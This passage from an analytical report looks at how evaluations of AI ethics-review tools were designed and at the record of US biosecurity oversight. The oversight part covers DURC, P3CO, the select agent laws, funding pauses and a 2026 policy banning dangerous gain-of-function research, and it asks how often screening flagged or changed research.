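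It is less clear whether the longer lists were better. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. The average scores did not change significantly in any group. But the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (weighted kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the scores were so noisy, the study could have missed a modest improvement or decline in quality.

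The experimenters asked participants to think of as many harms as possible and took the final measurement in the same session. They also supplied the applications, so participants had no project of their own to change. Some still suggested changes, such as letting people appeal when the software removes their posts, and one said it might not be worth continuing with the feature. The experiment did not test whether real users of Farsight abandon their projects, as a fictional teacher called Rosa abandons her AI writing tutor after using it in the paper's walkthrough.

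By contrast, research interns used Deng and colleagues' template on their own projects, but the study had no control group or follow-up. A straightforward way to combine the two designs would be to give a tool to a random half of the teams starting projects and compare what all the teams had built a year later.

### Evaluations by the people in charge

In all of these studies, people with a stake in the method took part in evaluating it.

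| Study | Comparison group | Measure closest to changed work | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, first year | None | Researchers' own reports of changes to their design | The ESR's founders and staff, with outside interviewers |
| STIR, 30 laboratories | Studies that did not use the protocol; not random | Adjustments that the embedded social scientists recorded | The project's leader |
| STIR, COVID-19 project | None | Changes in behaviour recorded over 12 weeks | A team that included the method's inventor |
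| *Farsight* | Written guide; random assignment | None; harms listed | The tool's designers |

This doesn't make the results wrong. People who design a method are often the only ones willing to spend months studying it, and some of these teams took precautions. Bernstein and colleagues brought in outside interviewers and published the criticisms they heard. One team member, a dean with authority over some of the researchers and panellists, stayed away from the data. The *Farsight* raters worked blind. But many outcomes depended on someone's judgment of whether a conversation had led to an adjustment, or whether a process had "influenced" a design, and in most cases that person either believed in the method or was talking to someone who did.

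The ESR's files already contain dated, written commitments from a large number of projects, many of which must by now have produced papers, software or datasets. An independent evaluator could take a random sample of these projects and look for the promised audit, safeguard or test with diverse users. That would show whether researchers kept their commitments, but not whether they would have done the same things without being asked.

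Answering the second question would require an experiment, which the ESR could run without letting a risky project through. In the first year, the panel cleared 25 of the 35 seed proposals without requiring a response, but still sent all of them comments. It could send comments to a random half of such low-concern projects and only a notice of approval to the rest. Evaluators who did not know which teams had received comments could then compare the finished research.

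## How often biology's screening found research of concern

Biologists have screened research for possible misuse for more than twenty years. The journals, funders and government agencies that have disclosed their results found very little research of concern. Either few projects are dangerous or the screeners missed many dangerous ones, and the counts alone don't show which.

### Who had to flag what

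Journals acted first. In 2003, a group of 32 editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for papers that someone might misuse. An editor could ask for changes to a paper or reject it if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits" (quoted in Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

The 2004 Fink report, by a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, aimed to catch problems before research began. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily, and proposed that existing biosafety committees review them. In 2007 a federal advisory board pointed out that almost any biology could count as dual-use, and proposed the narrower category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Under its plan, a project's lead scientist would be the first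 to decide whether the project was DURC.

The government adopted its first general policy in 2012, after a dispute over two papers on bird flu. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the rules that followed. Under the 2012 policy, funding agencies had to look for projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could be expected to have any of seven listed effects. If such a project also met the definition of DURC, the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could refuse funding if the plan was inadequate. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions that took federal money to check their own projects in a similar way.

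The P3CO review began in 2017 and covered only enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A funding agency had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one to the US health department. The agency could not fund the proposal if the department's reviewers rejected it.

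In 2024 the White House merged these policies into a single broader one, due to take effect in May 2025. President Trump rescinded it before it took effect.

| Rule | Who had to look | What they looked for | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 journal guidelines | Editors and peer reviewers | Papers likely to do more harm than good | The journal |
| 2004 Fink report (a proposal) | Local biosafety committees | Seven kinds of experiment | The same committees |
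| 2012 DURC policy | Funding agencies | 15 agents combined with seven effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 DURC policy | Researchers and their institutions | The same | A committee of at least five at the institution, with the funding agency |
| 2017 P3CO review | Funding agencies | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The health department |
| 2024 policy | Institutions and funding agencies | Broader versions of both categories | Never took effect |

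The federal policies all depended on government funding, so a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them.

### Thirty-one manuscripts out of 90,000

Rappert collected most of the available counts.

| Screener | Screened | Picked out | Stopped on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
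| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 grant proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 grant applications | 0 |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), outside projects, 2012 | 381 projects with high-consequence agents | 10 | Not given |
| NIH, in-house projects, 2012 | 404 projects with high-consequence agents | 0 | Not given |

The microbiology journals sent their three manuscripts for an extra biosecurity review. The National Research Council's committee instead reported that four manuscripts at these journals were modified. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, turned down the two later applications, though it did so because of their scientific quality.

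These counts are far lower than scientists' own reports suggest. In the 2007 survey of US life scientists, about 5% placed their current work in one of seven categories of concern, which closely resemble the Fink report's. If 5% of manuscripts had fallen into those categories, the microbiology journals would have found 800 and Nature's publisher 3,700.

That comparison is too crude to take literally. A scientist with one risky project also writes papers about other things, and a paper can fall into a category without being dangerous enough for an editor to single it out. But even if only one in ten of those scientists' papers concerned the risky work, the microbiology journals should have had about 80 such papers, and they sent three for extra review.

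NIH picked out a larger share, 10 of 785 projects, because it had already narrowed the search to work with the most dangerous agents. All ten were at outside institutions. If in-house projects had been just as likely to qualify, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. NIH's own scientists may have been doing safer work, or their reviewers may have read the definition more narrowly.

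Many journals did not screen at all. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

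*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that when editors had concerns about a paper, they almost always published it in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security precautions. Those additions mostly changed the paper's wording. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have on several occasions persuaded authors to remove or alter details, which changed what was released.

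Authors sometimes held back information without being asked. Rappert describes a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. The team had consulted several federal agencies, and the journal agreed to publish without the sequence. A count of what journals flagged or rejected could easily miss a decision like this.

### Why reviewers might find so little

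Rappert gives several reasons why reviewers would find little research of concern even if more existed, and he doesn't take the low counts as proof that research is safe.

Reviewers usually judge one paper or proposal at a time. Most papers add only a little to earlier work, so their defenders can argue that the worrying part was already public. Rappert points to the 2005 papers that completed a long series of funded and published studies on the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Funders could have discussed years earlier whether to support that research, but by 2005 editors could only decide whether to publish the final papers.

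Many of the systems also relied on scientists to report their own research. Rappert cites studies in which few researchers knew much about the misuse of biology, and notes that people who judge their own projects have a conflict of interest. In the 2007 survey, many scientists whose work fell into its seven categories did not consider that work dual-use, which supports his first point.

Even a well-informed reviewer would struggle to estimate the danger, because they would have to predict whether an unknown person will use a finding to cause an unspecified harm, when they might do so and what defences will exist by then. Biologists seldom know much about the abilities or intentions of terrorists. The 2007 proposal set out a procedure for reviewing research but gave no method for weighing a possible attack against a possible vaccine.

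Without a method for weighing risks against benefits, the outcome depends on which of the two has to be proved. Rappert observes that people in these debates generally assume research will bring benefits but want evidence of any risk. Identifying a danger can even make research seem more valuable, because it may help others prepare defences. He thought it highly unlikely that reviewers working this way would ever find that the risks outweighed the benefits. As far as he could tell in 2014, no formal civilian review since 2003 had reached that conclusion.

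The last two reasons better explain why reviewers rarely stop research than why so few papers are flagged. A reviewer who suspects a risk can ask for a second opinion without fully estimating it. The low number of flags is more likely due to self-reporting and the habit of judging papers one at a time.

The rival explanation is that very little research is dangerous. The advisory board that defined DURC expected few cases. Rappert reports that the head of NIH's infectious disease institute knew of no project in recent decades that NIH later decided it should not have funded or published. Some scientists may also have dropped risky work before any journal or funder saw it, as some respondents to the 2007 survey said they had.

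However, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kinds of research most likely to raise concern. One would expect this to increase the number of flagged projects. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argue that the dual-use label never worked as a way to identify research that might need closer scrutiny.

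Both explanations are probably partly right. Most biology poses little danger of this kind, but a system that flags one manuscript in 2,600, as the one at Nature's publisher did, could miss most of the dangerous papers without anyone noticing. One test, which no one seems to have tried, would be to have an independent panel read a random sample of the papers that journals passed without comment, mixed with some that they flagged. The papers would have to be about dangerous pathogens, because a sample from all of biology might contain no cases.

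### Four projects in seven years

The P3CO review is the clearest case, because it covered the most dangerous research and could stop its funding. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page of the health department office that coordinated the process, lists all four projects that reached the review.

| Referred | Decision on the high-risk work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH funded it on the new terms |
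| 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIH funded it on the new terms |
| 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH removed the high-risk part and funded the rest |
| 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of the project |

A funding pause in 2014 had affected the two projects referred in 2018, and their researchers had spent the money on other work in the meantime. The reviewers found no equally effective way to answer the same questions at lower risk. They recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and the funder made these changes terms of the awards. ASPR does not say what the changes were, so they could have affected the methods or only the procedures.

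In the other two cases, the review changed the choice of project, at least for federal funding. Scientific reviewers had already judged all four proposals good research, so NIH might well have funded the high-risk parts if the department had not objected. Such direct evidence that review changed the choice of project is rare.

Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, though, and they were probably among the most worrying. If agencies had also referred milder proposals, the reviewers would presumably have passed more of them unchanged. The researchers could also have sought private or foreign funding, which the policy did not cover.

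The department's criteria help explain why the review could end in a refusal. The White House guidance behind the review required that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, that the benefits justify the risks and that no safer method would work as well. Epstein considers the first requirement the most important. If a pathogen would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a real outbreak. A reviewer can apply that test without estimating the chance of a terrorist attack. But when the health department adopted the principles, it said only that its reviewers would "consider" them, and Epstein doesn't know whether this affected any decision.

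### The projects that nobody referred

Epstein writes that the people who had helped design the policy were quite surprised to see only four projects in seven years. He compares that number with a 2024 survey of biosafety staff at US institutions, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their workplace did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and another 44 didn't know. Several of the 63 may work at the same place, but even if five of them worked at each institution, there would be about a dozen institutions, some probably with more than one project.

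Epstein concludes that either the staff misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover, and finds neither possibility reassuring. The wording of the survey makes some misunderstanding likely. The survey covered research that "may" generate such pathogens, while the policy required a reasonable expectation that it would. The survey team also meant its term to include potential pandemic pathogens in general, but the policy applied only to enhanced ones.

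The count leaves out some work because the 2017 policy exempted surveillance of circulating diseases and the development and production of vaccines, even when these made a pathogen more dangerous. The government's advisers had recommended reviewing any project that produced such a pathogen, whatever its purpose. The 2024 policy would have removed the exemptions and covered somewhat less virulent pathogens, so it would probably have produced more referrals.

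Researchers could also avoid a referral by changing their plans. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a committee at the NIH institute for infectious diseases that decided which proposals needed the department's review. If a proposal needed review, the researchers could proceed with it, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. A team that removed a risky experiment would have changed its research because of the policy without being counted among the four. GAO doesn't say how many teams did so. The P3CO record could therefore understate the policy's effect as well as its failures.

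Three years earlier, in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO had criticised the test for referral. The policy gave funding agencies no standard for deciding when a result was "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could judge the same proposal differently, and the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that the department write a standard and publish more about who did the reviews and how they applied the criteria.

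NIH's funding of coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much could depend on the policy's wording. NIH decided that a renewed grant did not need P3CO review, but ordered the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to much higher levels than the original. This condition suggests NIH thought an increase was possible but not likely enough to trigger a referral. Epstein notes that others may disagree with the decision, but the policy left NIH free to make it.

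The 2024 policy finally defined a "reasonably anticipated" result as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain. That definition lapsed when the president rescinded the policy. The department had not carried out either of GAO's recommendations by December 2025.

### What the public can't see

GAO's 2026 audit found that the department's agencies had procedures for assessing risky pathogen research and could refuse to fund it, but published few of the results. NIH officials told the auditors that the agency had supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents listed in the DURC policies. The agencies had told the White House, but not the public, what their reviews found and how they planned to reduce the risks.

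Without that information, outsiders can't work out how often review changes a project. They would need to know how many proposals the agencies examined, how many they altered and how many they turned down because of the risk. Two of the four agencies in the audit supported publishing such totals. A third, the Food and Drug Administration, said it did not publish such information because it was not required to. It also said it had never refused to fund or approve a pathogen project because of the risks.

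It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a description of why an experiment is dangerous could help an attacker, but publishing totals carries much less risk. GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks and the number of projects, as appropriate. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be transparent once a new policy was in place.

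### How biosafety staff apply the rules

The survey Epstein cites, reported in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024), also covered how the rules worked in practice. The researchers sent it to 1,096 biosafety contacts and analysed answers from 520 people in the United States, many of whom skipped some questions.

Staff in larger biosafety teams were much more likely to say that their institution did research subject to the DURC policy. Among respondents who answered yes or no, 56% said it did where at least five people worked on biosafety, compared with 14% where only one person did. Institutions that do risky research probably hire more safety staff, but larger teams may also notice more of this research. If so, some of the low counts are partly due to having too few staff to find it.

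About 45% of those who answered said that their workplace also reviewed experiments the policy didn't cover, such as those involving an unlisted pathogen. But respondents gave the rules mediocre ratings for reducing risk, averaging 2.80 out of 5 for the DURC policy and 2.65 for the pandemic-pathogen policy. Academic staff rated the funding for oversight under these two policies at 2.13 and 1.83, respectively, compared with 2.87 for the select agent rules, which have the force of law. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements of risk, and the respondents might gain from larger budgets.

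### When experts review the same project

Even with enough staff, two institutions might reach different decisions about the same experiment. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from an international student competition, using questions adapted from the government's guide to DURC reviews. Between eight and eleven experts assessed each project.

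On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts were no more consistent than the students. The experts also chose from eight possible measures, such as extra training, tighter security, a change of method or stopping the project. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on whether to recommend a given measure about 60% of the time. This is hardly better than chance, because the experts recommended about 30% of the measures on average, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time.

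The experts disagreed just as widely about the field as a whole. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of projects have little or no DURC potential. If specialists who have read the official definition differ this much, the number of projects a screener flags may depend as much on the screener as on the research.

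Eight experts assessed a project that aimed to protect crops from disease, and two of them wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculated that if an institution drew a committee of five at random from a large group with the same mix of views, the chance that nobody on it would want to stop the project is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 24%. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. A committee that starts without a dissenter is also unlikely to gain one, because discussion tends to strengthen a view that everyone already shares.

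The study probably exaggerates the disagreement in real reviews. Its reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers, and Greene and colleagues deliberately picked borderline projects. None of the four projects would have required formal review under the DURC policy, because they did not involve the listed agents. Committees may agree much more readily about a plainly dangerous virus. Still, expert judgment and the policy's definitions matter most in borderline cases.

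One result is also relevant to impact statements. The students rated each project's risk after reading about it and again after answering a long series of questions about possible harms and benefits. Their average rating did not change, so there is no sign that answering the questions made them more worried overall, though some may have raised their ratings while others lowered them.

### Fear of a paper exercise

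In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists met for two days in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the new policy due to take effect the following May. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many did not know how to apply it.

Participants asked what "directly" and "reasonably" meant, and expected institutions to differ in their answers. The policy required a plan to reduce the risks of any DURC project, but participants could not tell whether this meant using a different organism, restricting publication or not doing the research. One asked who would judge such a plan, since "I might just say, do good and be well". On the scale of changes, those options range from changing how research is released to changing which project is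 chosen, and the policy left each institution to work out which was needed.

Some participants doubted that the extra work would make anyone safer. One said that, apart from how the data were presented, "we do not manage it any differently". Another predicted that lead scientists would "become wordsmiths", learning to describe their experiments in terms that avoided review.

The workshop can't show whether this would have happened, because the policy never took effect. The organisers also chose participants by invitation, and people who expect a policy to bring them a heavy new workload have reason to dwell on its faults. Several thought that only a law that carried real penalties and also covered privately funded work would achieve much. But the participant who predicted the wordsmiths thought that much of the select agent regulation, already law, had become a paper exercise too.

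## What happened when biology's rules became binding

For more than twenty years, the United States has regulated the most dangerous pathogens with the kind of law some of the Reno participants wanted, one with real penalties. It has also cut off federal money for categories of pathogen research, first in 2014 and again in 2025. These rules were hard to ignore, and each took effect on a known date, so we can compare what researchers did before and after.

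### The select agent laws

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the laws to a purchase in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law barred him from owning them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed pathogens and toxins. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress also restricted who could possess these select agents. Laboratories now had to register even if they only stored one, and the government ran background checks on everyone with access.

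Dias, Reyes-González, Veloso and Casman (2010) tried to measure how these laws affected research. They compared the number of papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with the funding for that research, before and after 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The table uses the averages that Morse reports.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Divided by | Implied cost per paper |
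|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | $59,000, then $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | $71,000, then $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | $38,000, then $59,000 |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend, they would have produced about 11 and 9 papers per million dollars after 2002, instead of 3 and 6. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

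The laws did not shrink either field. The number of papers published each year rose markedly, even after excluding reviews and other papers the laws did not affect. New scientists also entered the field faster than the extra funding alone would predict, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Many soon left, though Morse suggests some may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and changed fields.

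### Other explanations for the rising cost

Research funding for both pathogens also grew after the attacks of 2001, and a surge of money can lower the number of papers per dollar even without a new law. Funders pay for buildings and equipment years before a laboratory publishes anything, and they may support projects they would once have rejected. If anthrax funding had grown tenfold and papers had only doubled, the number of papers per million dollars would have fallen from 17 to 3.4.

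The type of research may also have changed. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory costs far more than studying a gene in a dish, but each may lead to a single paper. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for this. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants, although that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

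*Klebsiella* is a poor match for the other two organisms because scientists can study it in an ordinary laboratory and it attracted no comparable surge in biodefence funding. The comparison therefore controls for general inflation but not for the funding surge. The tuberculosis bacterium might have been a better choice, since it requires high containment but is not a select agent.

The laws also don't easily explain the gap between anthrax and Ebola, because they covered both. The gap may exist because Ebola research already took place in maximum-containment laboratories, which may have needed fewer new security measures, or because anthrax, the weapon used in 2001, drew more money into expensive development work. The findings on international collaboration are no easier to interpret. Dias and colleagues found that joint papers with foreign scientists became less common in anthrax research,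 but only in work that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where the laws should have mattered least.

Scientists' accounts link some of the delays and spending more directly to the rules. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman told Grant that some interviewees said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going on guards, cameras and walls. The virologist Lisa Hensley recalled getting clearance for the Army's highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to start training in a lower-security one. The Army had also added its own requirements, so the select agent laws did not cause all of that delay.

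The laws almost certainly made research slower and more expensive, but these data can't show by how much. Scientists who complained about the burden did not necessarily oppose regulation. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated.

### Researchers who left regulated work

In about 2018, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues spoke to researchers, safety staff, companies and diagnostic laboratories for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. They wanted to find out what people had given up, because a ratio of papers to dollars can't show which experiments never took place.

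When the government made the coronavirus that causes SARS a select agent in 2012, many researchers shut down their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. One of them had worked with a different select agent before and did not want to repeat the paperwork. The rule changed which projects they chose, even though no official had rejected anyone's research. Seven years later, a related virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic. No one can say whether the abandoned programmes would have helped, but the case shows that a regulated pathogen can turn out to be more important than anyone expected.

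The DURC policy of 2014 had a similar effect on scientists who used tiny amounts of botulinum toxin as a laboratory tool. The policy covered these amounts, although the select agent rules exempted them. At one university, five of ten researchers withdrew from the programme that covered this work, and at another, nine of ten did. They looked for a substitute or, if none was suitable, adjusted their research.

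Those 14 of the 20 researchers changed their methods, a much larger share than the 14% of traced ICLR papers whose methods changed after an ethics flag. But the universities were not a random sample, and the researchers were trying to avoid a review, not responding to its findings. Safety staff suspected that so many switched because they were less used to biosecurity rules than scientists who specialised in select agents. The policy may therefore have most affected researchers whose work was fairly safe and who could easily switch. That could still be a good outcome if the substitutes worked as well and were less toxic, but Berger and colleagues did not measure either.

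Other researchers continued but worked more slowly. One estimated that administration took up 20% to 25% of his time, and graduate degrees involving select agents took one to two years longer than average. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods for killing select agents worked. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method, so they could not take samples out of containment for further experiments. The rule did address a known danger. It followed the discovery that Defense Department laboratories had shipped anthrax samples that might still have been alive.

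Some institutions gave up select agents altogether. Twenty-seven withdrew their registrations in 2015 and 16 in 2016, for reasons that included paperwork, a change of research focus and the transfer of work to another institution. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 at the end of 2015 to 276 at the end of 2016, which suggests that almost no new ones joined that year. Removing a pathogen from the list is also difficult. According to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, there are no public criteria for doing so, and the only two changes to the most tightly controlled group since its creation have been additions.

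At least one large drug company closed some of its own select agent laboratories and paid contract research firms to do the studies instead. The government covered much of the cost through its biodefence contracts. Berger and colleagues also warn that trained scientists may take their skills abroad, but they give no count of those who did. They call all their findings illustrative because they spoke to only a limited number of people.

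### The bird flu papers

The select agent laws control who may hold a pathogen, but they did not settle whether a scientist cleared to hold one should make it more dangerous. The government had no general policy on that question in late 2011, when its biosecurity advisory board received two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two research teams had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu.

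The board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details that could help an attacker. In March 2012 it instead supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Epstein notes that the board had no legal power over either paper. The altered viruses already existed, so its original advice would have changed only what the teams released.

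The controversy also interrupted the research. Thirty-nine flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed in January 2012 to stop work meant to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. The moratorium delayed the research but did not end it, and because it was voluntary, the researchers could decide when to resume.

A binding rule followed in February 2013, when the US health department adopted a framework that let it block funding for such experiments. A project had to meet seven criteria, which became the model for the criteria in the later P3CO review. In effect, the moratorium gave officials time to write a rule that applied before the next experiment began. According to Epstein, the government's 2012 DURC policy would have caught the original bird flu projects at the proposal stage if it had existed earlier.

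### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 government laboratories had a series of accidents. They shipped live anthrax that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of this involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but it renewed doubts about whether any laboratory could do so safely. On 17 October the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. (MERS is another disease caused by a coronavirus.)

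The pause was only partly binding on work already under way. ASPR, the health department office that later coordinated the P3CO review, explained in a Q&A at the time that the government would release no new money for such experiments. The government had stopped work under contracts, but the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants. ASPR called the affected projects a "small subset" of ongoing work.

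Research could continue under two exemptions. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, testing of natural viruses was exempt unless scientists expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Epstein stresses "urgently" because necessary research that could wait for a new policy did not qualify.

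NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered. It judged that the original grant for the Wuhan coronavirus research fell outside it, but imposed the same condition on viral growth that it later attached to the renewed grant. Even a complete halt in funding therefore depended on officials' predictions about future experiments.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird flu teams, already had government approval for further transmission studies. In comments quoted by NPR (2014), he said that those studies would now stop and that NIH had yet to say whether the pause applied to other projects. He argued that repeated pauses would slow improvements to vaccines and antiviral drugs, and that it would never be possible to satisfy critics "who call for 'zero risk'".

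The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced the P3CO review. Two frozen projects later passed this review with changes, after a delay of several years. Scientists with foreign or private sponsors could have carried on throughout, but it isn't clear whether any work moved to escape the pause. The pause remained in force for other US departments because none of them set up its own review.

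### The suspensions of 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". In a June notice carrying out the order, NIH said it would end support for such research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research.

NIH's leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute for a list of projects that might fall under the definition. The staff compiled one, then removed the projects they did not consider dangerous. NIH called this assessment inappropriate in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list so that the projects could be temporarily paused. Officials would decide later which projects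 met the definition.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation. Many of the tuberculosis awards were for basic studies of the bacterium. Memoli's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

By contrast, the P3CO review received four projects in seven years. The difference shows how much the number depends on who has to justify a decision. Under P3CO, officials referred a project only if they expected a dangerous result, whereas in 2025 NIH paused projects first and left the assessment of danger for later. The definitions also differ, so the new list does not prove that P3CO missed 200 dangerous projects.

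These suspensions are some of the clearest evidence that a rule changed research, because the projects already had funding and NIH stopped them for a stated reason. It is much less clear whether they made the public safer, since NIH had deliberately set aside its own staff's judgment of which projects were dangerous. ASM (2025), the main US society for microbiologists, argued in a letter to the NIH director on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable by delaying treatments and diagnostic tests.

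### The ban of July 2026

The permanent rules came in July 2026 with the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaced the DURC and P3CO policies, dropping their lists of agents and exemptions for a broad test of risk. The test starts with seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, making a vaccine less effective against it, making it resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent.

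| Type of research | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Allowed if an independent review finds that the ban does not apply |
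| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Takes place in such a country, or abroad under a listed institution or person | Banned |
| Other risky research abroad | Could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk |

Under P3CO, officials could approve a very dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. The new policy bars all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, although a footnote calls for weighing benefits to medicine against possible harm. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern.

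Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposal falls into either gain-of-function category. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and write a plan, which must include changes to the experiments that prevent a prohibited outcome. A new independent review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The funding agency makes the final decision. The review body's independence is limited because the agencies set it up.

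Two provisions address weaknesses in the earlier reviews. The new body may audit up to 25% of scientists' attestations that their work was not covered, which could reveal how many risky projects the scientists miss. It must also publish its recommendations each year, within security and confidentiality limits. If it does both, outsiders will be able to judge this review far better than they could judge P3CO.

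Scientists whose research unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institution can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

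The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Another passage gave agencies until January 2027 to set their own rules. By early December, there was no sign of published guidance or a first decision. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects NIH paused in 2025 must wait for both the guidance and the review body. If neither is in place, some tuberculosis researchers have been waiting for well over a year.

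### The dispute over the wording

Supporters think some experiments are too dangerous to fund at all. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit ban on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". In a web summary with the same title as the policy, ASPR argued that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard. ASPR also said it is not intended to impede basic research and does not prohibit developing essential medicines. Supporters can also cite the small number of P3CO referrals as evidence that a narrower rule, under which officials decided what to refer, let most risky work through.

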